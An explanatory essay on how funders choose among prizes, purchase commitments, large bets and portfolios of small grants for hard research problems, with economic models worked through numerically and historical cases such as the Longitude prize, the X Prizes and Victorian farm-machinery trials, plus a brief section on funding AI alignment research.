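# Prizes, large bets and many small grants as ways to fund hard research problems

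## What the funding models are and what they have to cope with

A funder can pay for work on an unsolved problem by offering a prize to whoever solves it or by making a large bet on one team that it trusts. It can also divide the same sum into a broad portfolio of small grants for people with different ideas, accepting that most of those ideas will fail. The US federal government spends about $150 billion a year on research and development, through more than a dozen kinds of payment. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* that its officials have no systematic way of choosing among them, so it is natural to fall back on whatever the agency has always used. They think that picking a method because it is new is no better.

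### What the funder does not know

Unlike someone buying office chairs, a research funder may not know which approach will work, who can carry it out or what the work will cost. In the worst case, the funder would not recognise a solution if they were shown one.

Clancy and colleagues reduce most of this to three questions: whether the funder can state the problem area, whether it can specify a solution in terms somebody could check, and whether it can identify capable people in advance. Clancy works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety research on a large scale.

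Specifying a solution is much harder for a funder than stating a problem. A grant may need only a description such as "work to improve pandemic preparedness", but a promise to pay for success needs a target closer to "a vaccine that is at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus". A funder can pick people without having the expertise itself, by relying on expert panels, calls for proposals and track records. This works only if those signals correlate with ability and capable people exist. In a young field they may not, in which case people need to be trained first.

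Each "no" rules out some funding options. A funder who can't describe a solution can't promise to pay for one on delivery. There is also little reason to pay teams in advance without being able to tell strong ones from weak ones. If both problems apply, the scheme leaves only tax credits, general support for building up the field, and a reward for whichever entry turns out best. Clancy and colleagues concede that in practice the answers are matters of degree.

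Funders also rarely know what the research will cost. *Innovation inducement prizes*, Williams's review of the economics, repeats the observation that rewarding inventors would be fairly easy if governments knew what technologies cost to develop and what they were worth. Usually they know neither, and the inventors know more. Challenge Works, which designs and runs prizes and so has an interest in the matter, counts it as an advantage of prizes that the sponsor does not have to estimate the cost of the research. This is only half true, because the sponsor still has to set a sum, and one far below the cost will attract nobody, while one far above it wastes money.

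### Push and pull

Economists sort funding by what triggers the payment. In *push funding*, the funder pays before the work is done, whatever the result. A research grant is the standard case. In *pull funding*, the funder pays only for results, as with a prize or a promise to buy.

If the work fails, the funder loses its money under push funding, while the teams lose theirs under pull funding. Teams that risk their own money have a strong reason to work hard and a reason to stay out unless they think they can succeed, which spares the funder some of the work of choosing them. But pull funding also excludes anyone who cannot afford to wait for payment.

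Pull funding also depends on teams trusting the sponsor to pay. If the target is vague, a sponsor can reject a good solution and keep the money, and a court may have trouble deciding otherwise. Because teams can anticipate this, they put in less effort than the reward seems to justify, which economists call the hold-up problem. A precise target therefore protects both the teams and the funder.

### Prizes and promises to buy

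With a prize, the funder fixes the target and leaves open who will reach it and how. The funder of a *completion prize* announces it in advance and pays only when somebody reaches the whole goal. The usual example is the Longitude prize, which the British government offered in 1714 for a method of measuring longitude. A *staged prize*, or incremental prize, divides the money into payments for partial progress toward a larger goal, or for the best result so far.

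Clancy and colleagues also distinguish absolute prizes, which reward meeting a fixed technical target, from relative prizes, which reward outperforming the other entrants. A completion prize is always absolute, while a staged prize can be either. Relative prizes are less demanding for the sponsor, who has to rank the entries but need not specify what a full solution would look like. The sponsor still needs a measure to rank them by, and if that measure is poor, the prize will still go to whoever does best on it.

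A *purchase commitment* is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a future product at a set price if it meets a specification. Economists call this an advance market commitment. In Williams's illustrative example of a vaccine, poor countries, or others on their behalf, pay an affordable price of perhaps $1 per treatment. Sponsors promise to add, say, $15 per treatment, up to a maximum number of treatments. In return, the developer accepts a cap on the long-run price or agrees to license the technology to other manufacturers. If the countries do not want it, the developer gets nothing, even if the vaccine meets the specification. The arrangement suits products that people buy by the unit, but it is hard to see how it would work for a theorem.

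In all of these, the sponsor makes its promise before the work is done. A *retroactive prize* instead rewards good work already done, without a target announced in advance. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, calls such awards recognition prizes, gives the Nobel prizes as an example, and distinguishes them from inducement prizes, which are for goals that nobody has yet reached. The hope of a Nobel may motivate a young chemist, but it does not tell her which problem to work on. Retroactive prizes appeal to funders because a funder may be able to recognize good work even when it could not have specified that work in advance.

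### Large bets and broad portfolios

A *large bet* is a big sum that a funder commits up front to one team, institute or managed programme. The funder chooses the people and lets them change the plan as they learn, usually because it trusts them to do so well. Managed programmes are a slightly odd case because the money may reach many laboratories, but the funder is still betting on the programme director's judgement. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military research agency, programme directors have the authority to run a set of projects towards a chosen breakthrough.

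A *broad portfolio* consists of many small grants spread over different people and approaches, most of which the funder expects to fail. The funder specifies little beyond the field and the size of each grant. Someone still has to read the applications, judge the applicants and turn most of them down, but each mistake costs little.

Spreading money across several approaches reduces risk only to the extent that they can fail independently. Clancy and colleagues warn that approaches which share a scientific assumption or face the same regulatory barrier may all fail together, even when the funder thinks it has hedged. They recommend giving the funder more discretion, either to back a few distinct approaches or to steer grantees toward different ones. A funder running an open contest has no such control over who tries what.

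*Staged funding* gives small grants to many projects, then larger grants to those that show promise, so it starts as a broad portfolio and ends closer to a large bet. Unlike a staged prize, it is push funding, and the grantee keeps the first grant even if the project produces nothing. The funder has to be able to recognise promise early, which is easier in some fields than in others.

### Checking a claimed solution

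*Verification* means checking whether a claimed solution solves the problem. Sometimes there is little room for dispute. For example, the Wolfskehl prize offered money to the first person to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line.

In 1992, as Williams recounts, a group of electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator that met certain technical and environmental standards. Whirlpool won with its design in 1993, but most of the money depended on the company selling at least 250,000 of the refrigerators by 1997. Sales fell short, which many observers blamed on the price, and Whirlpool never collected the prize. Without the sales condition, the utilities would have paid for a refrigerator that met all their written requirements but that too few people wanted.

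More careful drafting can narrow this gap but is unlikely to close it, because the sponsor writes the specification before anyone has seen the solution, so somebody has to exercise judgement afterwards. Williams, drawing on joint work with the economist Michael Kremer, argues that essentially every way of rewarding innovation leaves some room for judgement, and that the schemes differ in how much they allow and who exercises it. The refrigerator contest left it to shoppers, a neat solution that isn't available for research whose results nobody buys.

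Grant-makers have this problem too, because they need to judge the results of the last grant before they decide on the next one. But they pay whatever the results, so a wrong judgement does not cost them a prize purse.

### A few projects with most of the value

Research funders also have to cope with *heavy-tailed returns*, where a few projects produce most of the total value. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from private firms and universities. The top tenth accounted for between 48% and 93% of total returns, depending on the data set. At the low end of that range, the average project in the top tenth earned about eight times as much as the average project in the rest, and at the high end about 120 times as much.

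Scherer and Harhoff conclude that a long list of failures should not count against a technology programme, and that a funder often has to support a sizeable array of projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success. People who favour broad portfolios rely on this conclusion. But Scherer and Harhoff also find that returns are so lopsided that luck does not average out even across a large number of projects. Two funders with equally good judgement can therefore end up with very different records.

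The pattern also doesn't justify small grants by itself. A funder who could identify the best tenth in advance should put all its money there. The case for spreading money depends on nobody being able to do this, and how far this is true varies by field. The data cover economic returns to inventions, so applying them to basic research requires a further assumption, since much of the value of basic research never becomes anyone's income.

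### What the money added

*Additionality* is the research that would not have happened without the funding. Williams explains it with the Archon X Prize for Genomics, which was still open when she wrote. It offered $10 million for a way of sequencing 100 human genomes in 10 days at less than $10,000 each. A team that met the target might have done so without the prize, because a number of firms were already investing in better sequencing before the announcement. The sponsors may well have chosen the goal because it looked useful, and it could have looked useful to other investors for the same reasons.

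This is why counting winners is a poor way to judge whether prizes work. Williams looked at a list of about 200 prizes compiled by the consultancy McKinsey and found that sponsors had awarded all but a handful. But some of the winning technologies might have been developed without a prize.

The number of entries is no better as a measure, because some entrants submit work they had already started and others drop equally valuable work to compete. Paper counts have the same defect for grants. A funder that picks productive researchers can point to many papers, because those researchers write many papers whoever funds them. Counts can also understate a prize's value. Challenge Works reports that prizes often do the most good through the networks they create and the attention they bring to a problem, even when nobody reaches the technical goal, and a count of winners would miss these benefits.

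Sometimes funding brings forward a result that would have happened anyway. Even if a vaccine would have reached poor countries eventually, a purchase commitment that gets it there several years sooner saves lives. The effect of any scheme also depends on who else is paying. Clancy and colleagues point out that a new prize does little where existing grants already support ample effort towards the same goal, but that grants for early exploration and a prize for the finished result can reinforce each other.

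To measure additionality, a researcher needs a comparison, such as similar technologies that no prize targeted. An experiment that randomly assigns people to different terms is better still. Williams and Challenge Works both admit that few studies of prizes manage this. Challenge Works says this is partly because sponsors tailor each prize to its problem, which makes prizes hard to compare. It adds that many of the difficulties also apply to other kinds of funding.

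### Alignment research

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, including systems more capable than people. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a grant fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on future ones. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that a funder can state without being able to say what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. Funders can agree on this and still want to fund the research differently. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that nobody yet knows which approaches will last, so the field needs independent teams whose ideas would still matter if today's dominant methods failed. For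 that reason, OpenAI has put money into the Alignment Project, which spreads its grants over dozens of projects. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts more weight on urgency. It argues that AI powerful enough to transform society may be only a few years away and that staff time is scarcer than money, so where the organisation has high conviction it wants to make large bets from the start, as it did with Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that fast progress takes a critical mass of researchers working closely together with plenty of computing power. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can pick the right team today, and whether there is time to find out by trying many.

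## The economics of the choice, worked through with numbers

Suppose a funder has $20M for a problem and needs only one success. Each serious attempt costs $1M and has a 5% chance of succeeding. If the funder makes twenty grants and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of a solution is therefore about 64%, so giving the whole $20M to a single team is better only if that team's chance of success is higher than that.

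To match twenty $1M grants, a single team given all the money needs to be about thirteen times as likely to succeed as one small team. The figure is below twenty because some small teams would solve a problem that another had already solved. The large team could easily be thirteen times as likely to succeed if the work needs equipment that costs more than $1M, since the small teams would then have almost no chance.

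The comparison also assumes that the funder can't tell good attempts from bad ones. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, gives a wartime example of how hard it can be to tell them apart. The American atomic bomb programme began with five methods of producing fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100M. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favourites. Officials cancelled its production plant eleven months later, after the method proved intractable.

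### When attempts fail together

The 64% figure assumes that the twenty attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that every attempt will fail, perhaps because they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, and that otherwise each has an independent 10% chance of success. Each attempt still has a 5% chance overall, so a reviewer reading one application at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 44%.

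More grants of the same kind barely help. Forty independent attempts would have an 87% chance of producing a solution, but forty that share the dead end have a 49% chance, and adding more can't raise that above 50%. Finding a second family of approaches helps more. If the funder makes ten attempts in each of two families, and each family has an independent 50% chance of being a dead end, the chance of a solution rises to 55% at no extra cost.

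Correlation lowers the chance of success a single team needs to match the grants from 64% to 44%. This helps less than it seems to if the team relies on the same assumption as everyone else, because its own chance then can't exceed 50%. To reach 44%, it would need an 88% chance of success when the assumption holds. A team that can recognise a dead end and change direction is in a much better position.

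### All at once or one at a time

A funder that paid for one attempt at a time and stopped at the first success would also have a 64% chance, and would spend $12.8M on average instead of $20M. But if each attempt takes a year, the funder might wait twenty years.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued for running attempts in parallel when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. He worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and was writing about Air Force procurement. His 1961 article on the subject uses a fighter aircraft as its example. A prototype costs $10M and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50M and 20 months. Otherwise the design needs another $100M and 50 months.

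With one prototype, the work is expected to cost $90M in total and take 58 months. A second prototype lowers this to $88M and 51 months, so it saves more than it costs. A third raises the total to about $91M but saves another four months, so three is the best number if a month's delay costs $1M.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building one prototype and starting again if it turned out badly. With up to three tries, this approach costs $80M and takes 66 months, which is cheaper but slower than any of Nelson's parallel plans. The better choice depends on how much the finished product is worth per year. The more it is worth, the more attempts Scherer would start at once.

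Funders can also run attempts in batches. In an earlier paper, Scherer looked for the cheapest way to reach a 95% chance of success within six rounds, with the same 5% chance per project as in our example. He found that the funder should start with 6 projects and, as long as every project fails, follow with 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. At $1M each, starting all sixty at once would cost $60M. The batches would cost about $23M on average, because the funder can usually stop early. Ten projects per round would cost about $24M, so the exact schedule matters little.

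These calculations assume that one success is enough and that a failure teaches the funder nothing about the remaining attempts. The case for parallel work is stronger if further successes are also valuable, but weaker if failures are informative, because the funder can then wait for early results before paying for more attempts. In the dead-end example, ten failures reduce the chance that these methods can solve the problem from 50% to 26%, and the next $1M buys a 2.6% chance of success. A funder that has already committed the full $20M can't use this information to stop early.

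### Paying for the same attempts with a prize

Now suppose the funder offers a prize instead. A team will enter if its chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, covers its $1M cost. With n equal entrants, the chance that somebody wins is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and each entrant has an equal share of it. Teams keep entering until the expected prize just covers the cost:

P × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / n = $1M

Economists call this the free-entry condition. To draw twenty entrants, the prize P has to be about $31.2M. The funder pays it only 64% of the time, so the expected payout is $20M, the same as the cost of the grants. The expected payout must equal the entrants' total spending because they break even on average.

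The size of the advertised prize is therefore a poor guide to what the funder gets for it. A $20M prize would draw only one team, with a 5% chance of success, while the same budget would fund twenty grants. The funder also has to keep the full $31.2M available, despite a 36% chance of never spending any of it.

The right prize size depends on the value of a solution. The twentieth attempt raises the chance of success by 1.9 percentage points, so it is worth its $1M cost if a solution is worth at least $53M. But a team decides whether to enter based on its own chance of winning, which includes cases where another team would have solved the problem anyway. If a solution were worth $53M and the prize were the full $53M, 48 teams would enter and together spend $48M, nearly the whole value of the solution.

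Brian Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts. A patent ties the reward to the value of the invention and so tends to attract too many researchers. A government that knows as much as the researchers can do better by contracting with the right number of teams or by setting a prize below the invention's full value, and the two work equally well. The ranking can change when researchers know more than the government does. A patent then lets them act on what they know about the invention's value. A fixed prize lets them act only on what they know about its cost and chance of success, and a contract for a set number of teams uses neither kind of knowledge.

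### What breaks the equality

The prize costs the same as the grants if entrants are identical, indifferent to risk, able to fund their own work and sure that the winner will be paid. This table shows the prize needed to attract all twenty teams when one of these conditions changes at a time. Grants to all twenty would cost $20M in every row.

| What changes | Prize | Expected payout | Chance of a solution |
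|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $31M | $20M | 64% |
| Ten teams have an 8% chance, ten have 2%, and each knows its own | $79M | $51M | 65% |
| Teams dislike risk and have $50M each | $43M | $28M | 64% |
| Teams see a 20% chance that the funder won't pay, though it will | $39M | $25M | 64% |
| Teams pick at random among twenty approaches | $42M | $20M | 48% |
| There is a 50% chance that all approaches are dead ends | $46M | $20M | 44% |

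The prize in the second row is so expensive because it has to be large enough to attract teams with a 2% chance of success, and the stronger teams then expect to collect about $4M each for $1M of work. A prize of about $18M would draw only the ten stronger teams. It would give a 57% chance of a solution for an expected payout of $10M, whereas ten grants awarded at random would cost the same and give a 40% chance. This is the best argument for prizes in the example, but it depends on teams judging their own chances correctly. If overconfident teams enter instead, the advantage shrinks.

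Risk and lack of capital are hard to separate. An entrant stakes $1M on a 3.2% chance of winning. In the table, each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a team, a standard way to model risk aversion. Under this assumption, a team with $50M would need a $43M prize to enter. A team with $5M would need more than $4 billion, because it would be staking a fifth of everything it has. Investors can take on some of this risk if the team convinces them that its idea is good. If only eight of the twenty teams can raise the money, the chance of a solution falls to 34%.

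Even a funder that always pays has to offer $39M if teams see a 20% chance of being cheated, so it has good reason to put the money in escrow and appoint outside judges.

Duplication also wastes money. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin observe that many of the possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge, so several teams can easily choose the same one. If twenty teams pick at random among twenty approaches, and a second try at the same approach adds nothing, they will cover only about thirteen. A grant-maker with a list of the approaches could assign one to each team and bring the chance of success back to 64%.

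Teams that can see what their rivals are doing will avoid some duplication, but not all. Suppose one approach has a 12% chance of working and the others have 5%. A second team that joins the first on the 12% approach has roughly a 6% chance of solving the problem first, which is better than the 5% it would have working alone on another approach, even though its work adds nothing to the overall chance of a solution. Grants don't automatically avoid duplication either, because reviewers who all like the same approach can fund it twenty times.

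### How many entrants to allow

So far each attempt has had a fixed size. When teams can choose how hard to work, they may do less as more rivals enter, because each entrant lowers the others' chances of winning. Curtis Taylor's *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995) models a tournament in which firms pay for successive random draws and the one with the best result at the deadline wins a fixed prize. Open entry is a mistake in this model because firms facing many rivals have too little reason to keep searching. The sponsor instead limits the number of firms and charges each an entry fee.

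Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee conclude in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (1999) that the best number of contestants is two in a large class of contests. Suppose a team's chance of winning equals its share of all the research done. Two teams competing for $57M would each spend a quarter of the prize, or $28.5M in total. Twenty teams would spend the same total competing for only $30M.

The sponsor can use entry fees to take back the large profits that teams expect in the two-team contest, which otherwise looks almost twice as expensive as the one with twenty. If opening a laboratory costs $1M before any research starts, and teams just break even after fees or subsidies, the sponsor pays $30.5M with two teams and $48.5M with twenty. The research is the same in both contests, so the extra $18M pays only for opening eighteen more laboratories.

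The choice of the two teams then matters a great deal. Fullerton and McAfee show that ordinary auctions for places in the contest may fail to select the best-qualified teams, and they propose an auction in which all the bidders pay. Their result also depends on a unit of research being equally useful whoever does it. If each team has an idea that the others lack, excluding eighteen teams loses their ideas as well as their laboratories, so there is again a case for twenty attempts.

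A further difficulty is that contestants give up as time passes. In the dead-end example, a contestant who has heard of no success has some reason to think that the others have failed and that the problem may be insoluble. Marina Halac, Navin Kartik and Qingmin Liu study this in *Contests for Experimentation* (2017), for a sponsor who has a fixed sum to give away and can't observe effort.

A sponsor that announces any success immediately does best to give the whole prize to the first team that succeeds. Under some conditions, it can get more research by keeping successes secret until the deadline and dividing the prize equally among everyone who succeeded. Contestants then can't take silence as a sign that everyone else has failed, which would discourage them. The prize has to be shared because contestants competing to be the only winner would worry that someone had already won. Neither change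 helps by itself. The sponsor must also be able to check successes privately, and contestants must trust it to keep the results secret, which may be difficult when a winner wants to publish.

### Combining grants and prizes

Twenty grants do as well as in the example only if the grantees put in the effort. *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke 2015) models a funder that can check what a researcher spends on equipment but can't observe effort, and may not know how able the researcher is. The best scheme in the model is a grant alone if only ability is hidden, and a prize alone if only effort is hidden and the researcher can always supply more of it.

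Prizes work badly when the funder can't tell how able each researcher is, because a prize large enough to attract weak researchers overpays strong ones. If the work costs $1M, a researcher with a 2% chance of success needs a $50M prize to break even on average. A researcher with an 8% chance expects $4M from the same prize, which is $3M more than the work costs. Under a grant that covers the cost, a strong researcher has much less to gain by posing as a weaker one.

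In Rietzke's model, the funder combines a grant with a prize when getting researchers to make an effort is a serious problem and their ability is also hidden. Suppose the $1M attempt consists of $800,000 of spending that the funder can audit and effort that costs the researcher the equivalent of $200,000. The attempt fails without that effort. Suppose also that success is worth $1M to the researcher through reputation. The funder pays the $800,000 up front. The researcher will make the effort only if a 5% chance of success is worth $200,000, so success must be worth $4M. Reputation provides $1M of that, and the funder adds a $3M prize. The prize has an expected cost of $150,000, which brings the funder's total expected cost to $950,000 per attempt.

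If reputation alone were worth $4M to the scientists, the funder could drop the prize and rely on the grant. Scientists who badly want to solve a problem may therefore need funding for the work more than a reward for solving it.

Rietzke also offers an explanation for matching grants, which require recipients to put in some of their own money. When funders can't observe ability, offering larger grants to abler researchers tempts weaker ones to exaggerate. Sharing the cost discourages this because weaker researchers' investments are less likely to pay off. He assumes that there is one researcher, that neither side is averse to risk, and that anyone can verify success. He also assumes only one round of work, so the model cannot capture the tolerance of early failure that Gustavo Manso's theory recommends.

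A prize doesn't have to be cash. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (2021), by Yeon-Koo Che, Elisabetta Iossa and Patrick Rey, considers a buyer who needs an idea and then a firm to carry it out. The buyer can reward a good idea by favouring its inventor when awarding the follow-on contract. The best scheme relies mainly on this and adds cash only when the innovation is valuable enough. The drawback is that the inventor may not be the cheapest firm for the job. The scheme also requires a project with a second stage to contract for, and a contract that can take the innovation's value into account.

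### Which question researchers choose

In all these models the funder has already chosen the problem. Funders of basic research often leave that choice to scientists, and the form of payment can then change what the scientists work on. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) arranges questions along a line, so that the answer to one helps people guess the answers to its neighbours. Guesses are less accurate for questions further from anything known.

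The immediate value of an answer is greatest at an intermediate distance beyond the frontier, because people could mostly have guessed a nearby answer, while a very distant one leaves a wide gap in which guesses are still poor. Let q be the most uncertainty at which society will still act on a guess. An answer at distance d beyond the frontier is then worth d − d²/(6q), for distances up to 4q, which peaks at d = 3q. Researchers stop short of 3q because more distant questions cost more to answer.

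The 2022 draft by Carnehl and Schneider gives a funder two tools: it can reduce the researcher's costs, as a grant does, or offer a reward for success that is more likely to go to harder questions. Up to a distance of 4q, the researcher's choice works out as

d = 3q × (1 − cost term + reward term)

The cost term is the cost of research per unit of distance, divided by the chance of success. The reward term is the reward divided by the level of difficulty at which a successful researcher is certain to receive it. A grant reduces the cost term, but even if research costs nothing, the researcher will go no further than 3q unless the funder also offers a reward.

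In Carnehl and Schneider's illustrative example, a researcher with no extra funding chooses a distance of about 2.1q and has a 36% chance of success. Spending the whole budget on cost reductions raises the chance to 42% and hardly changes the distance. Spending it all on rewards raises the distance to 3.2q and the chance to 47%, because the researcher has more reason to work hard.

That result depends on the assumption that harder questions are more likely to earn the reward, so it doesn't show that prizes in general make researchers more ambitious. In the same model, a flat bonus for any discovery would make them less ambitious, because they would try harder to succeed at something, and the simplest way to do that is to choose an easier question. A prize for one specified target is a separate case, since the sponsor has already decided how ambitious to be.

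A funder might want to go past 3q to make later research easier. Carnehl and Schneider call a question beyond that distance a moonshot. Answering one is less useful at first, but it gives later researchers a second fixed point, which makes the questions in between easier to answer. For this to be worthwhile, the funder has to be patient and the cost of research has to be moderate, because later researchers don't need the help if research is very cheap and probably won't fill the gap if it is very expensive. Moonshots are also less attractive when the field already has large gaps to fill, and a question can be so distant that nobody can build on the answer.

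In *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, Joshua Gans (2026) finds a similar limit using a simpler version of the model. If there are two periods and research is free, an ideal planner would never push the frontier outwards and then go back to fill the gap. The argument for moonshots therefore depends on research being costly.

The December 2024 version of *A Quest for Knowledge* suggests ways to encourage moonshots besides prizes, such as giving weight to citations in promotion decisions. It also suggests research consortia whose members don't have to produce immediate benefits, and cites evidence from structural biology that consortia make more novel discoveries of lower immediate value. Grants in this model can't make researchers more ambitious than 3q, but they can change the direction of research, because scientists move towards whichever topic has become cheaper to study.

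## Prizes paid only for a finished result

Economic models of prizes usually assume that everyone will know when a team has succeeded. The sponsor of a completion prize has to define success in writing, often years ahead, by setting a target and a test for it. The rules also need a deadline, a judge, a time of payment and terms for who will own the result.

A sponsor can easily set too many requirements for a prize. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that clinics in poor countries could use. The test had to be 99% accurate, cost less than 25 cents, work on noninvasive samples and give immediate results that a health worker with a primary education and two hours' training could interpret. Nobody claimed the money. Williams cites the policy writer Thomas Kalil, who blames the number of requirements, but a larger prize might also have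 produced a winner.

Testing the entries can cost more than the prize. The Royal Agricultural Society of England ran competitions for farm machinery from 1839, and its engineers tested reapers on working farms during the harvest. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, report that the trials cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, while the society's cash awards averaged about £140 a year over the century. The trials gave the judges grounds for withholding a prize. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries worked well enough, and a year later they awarded it to an improved version of a machine they had rejected.

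A deadline limits how long the sponsor has to keep the prize money available, and lets the sponsor insure against having to pay it. The organisers of the Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight paid a premium to an insurer, which agreed to cover the $10 million prize if somebody won it by the end of 2004.

Who owns the result also affects who enters. The Royal Society of Arts, an older British prize-giver, at first refused to reward patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit*, which matches several thousand of its prizes with patent records, finds that inventors with something valuable to sell usually patented it instead of seeking a prize. The agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize. A sponsor that wants other people to build on the result can buy the rights. The French government did this with Daguerre's photographic process in 1839, and many improvements followed.

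### The Longitude prize

The Longitude Act of 1714 offered £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude to within half a degree, and smaller sums for less accurate methods. The Earth turns through half a degree in two minutes, so a clock used to find longitude on a six-week voyage to the West Indies could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day. The Act appointed Commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, to judge the entries. According to History of Information, they could also make research grants of up to £2,000.

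John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, brought his first sea clock to London in 1735. The Navy took him and the clock to Lisbon and back the following year. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, on the way home he correctly identified a headland that the officers had mistaken for another, which meant the ship was 60 miles off course. But documents described in History Today's *Longitude* suggest that on the outward voyage the clock's error was far larger than the prize allowed. This may explain why Harrison did not try for the prize then and spent another 24 years on research.

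The Board of Longitude paid for much of John Harrison's research. In 1737 it agreed to give him £500, half of it in advance, to build a better clock. He found a fundamental flaw in this second clock and never sent it to sea, then spent 19 years on the third. The Board's instalments came to £4,315. This was push funding, which pays for research before it produces a result, so the longitude prize was partly a series of grants to Harrison.

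His fourth timekeeper looked like a large pocket watch, and nobody in the 1750s took watches seriously for precision work. His son William took the timekeeper to Jamaica in 1761. It seemed to do well, but the Commissioners judged the test insufficient, partly because nobody knew Jamaica's longitude precisely enough to check the watch against it. For the second trial, at Barbados in 1764, the Board sent astronomers to fix the island's position by observing Jupiter's moons. The watch kept time within the strictest limits in the Act.

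The Board then recommended paying Harrison £10,000 once he had explained how the watch worked. He would get the rest, less what he had already received, once other makers had shown they could produce similar watches. Parliament made these conditions law in 1765. The Harrisons thought they had already earned the full reward and that the Board had changed the rules. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, had helped test a rival astronomical method at Barbados. He now tested the watch at Greenwich for ten months and published poor results, which Harrison disputed. In 1773 Parliament gave Harrison a further £8,750. This brought his total to £23,065, more than the prize, but the Board never declared him the winner.

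*Law and Longitude*, a legal analysis of how a court might have ruled, finds that the Board interpreted the Act reasonably and was not improperly biased against clocks, though people usually tell this as the story of an inventor cheated by a committee. The Board had a good reason for its position, since a single watch that had taken one man decades to develop did not help a navy with hundreds of ships. But if Parliament wanted a method that other makers could copy, it would have done better to ask for one in 1714, when Harrison could still have planned for it.

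In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (2017), Burton and Nicholas assembled data on the inventors of marine chronometers to separate the effects of the different incentives. They argue that the prize attracted key inventors, the progress payments helped to fund research, and patents, which the rules allowed, led inventors to disclose their methods. In an earlier version with the same title (2015), Nicholas found that the timing of the progress payments had no systematic effect on entry or patenting. The payments may have kept Harrison working without attracting other inventors.

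### Two space prizes and a car prize

The Ansari X Prize had a much clearer test. It offered $10 million to the first private team to build a spacecraft that could carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres, and to fly it there twice within two weeks. The aircraft designer Burt Rutan won it in 2004 with money from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Brunt and colleagues note that 26 teams competed and together spent more than $100 million.

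The teams could win at most $10 million between them, so their spending would have been a bad investment if they had wanted only the prize money. Evidently they also wanted publicity, a place in history or a share of a future market in space tourism. Sponsors like to describe such spending as money that a prize has "leveraged". Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, guess that a large prize typically draws in 2 to 10 times its value in private money. They did not check the underlying figures, which include estimates of both 10 and 40 times for the Ansari prize. A high multiple is a bargain for the sponsor, but society still pays for all the teams, including those that duplicate each other's work.

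The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, relied on the same motives, but no team won the main prize. It offered $30 million in total, most of it for the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back video. The organisers extended the deadline several times, and the last one passed in March 2018. SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, continued without the prize and reached the Moon in 2019, but its lander crashed. That mission cost about $100 million.

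Both prizes were worth less than it cost to win them. The Ansari teams could attempt a suborbital flight with a rich backer's money and hope to sell tickets afterwards, but the lunar teams had to pay for a launch to the Moon with few likely customers. A prize that covers a fraction of the cost works only if someone else will pay the rest, and the sponsor may not know until the deadline whether anyone will.

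The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. Three teams shared the money in 2010. Fiona Murray and colleagues observed the contest, interviewed people and surveyed teams for *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012). They found that it differed from the prizes in economic theory in three ways. The specification was far more complicated than a single target, cash was only one of the incentives, and the organisers had to do a great deal of governing, which theorists tend to leave out. The study explains well how such a contest runs, but it can't show whether the prize made efficient cars arrive sooner, because it covers only one contest and has nothing to compare it with.

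### A century of farm machinery

The best statistical evidence comes from the agricultural society. Brunt and colleagues collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 and matched them with British patents. The society usually announced its prizes a year before each show, so the researchers could test whether categories of machinery with more prizes on offer attracted more entries and patents. Many prizes went to the best machine in a class, so they were not pure completion prizes, but the judges withheld them if no entry was good enough.

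Over the whole century, doubling the prize money in a category went with about 7% more entries, and each additional medal with 12% more. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same brought 23% more entries, but raising the average value brought slightly fewer. The typical cash prize was only about a third of the price of one winning machine, so manufacturers probably entered to win the society's mark of approval, which they could use in advertising.

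More entries need not mean more invention, and the society might have offered prizes in categories that were already advancing quickly. Brunt and colleagues therefore look at patents from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a schedule fixed in advance. An extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents in the category, and a gold medal with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the prize money added less than 1%. Medals had larger effects on patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, which suggests that the extra patents weren't all trivial.

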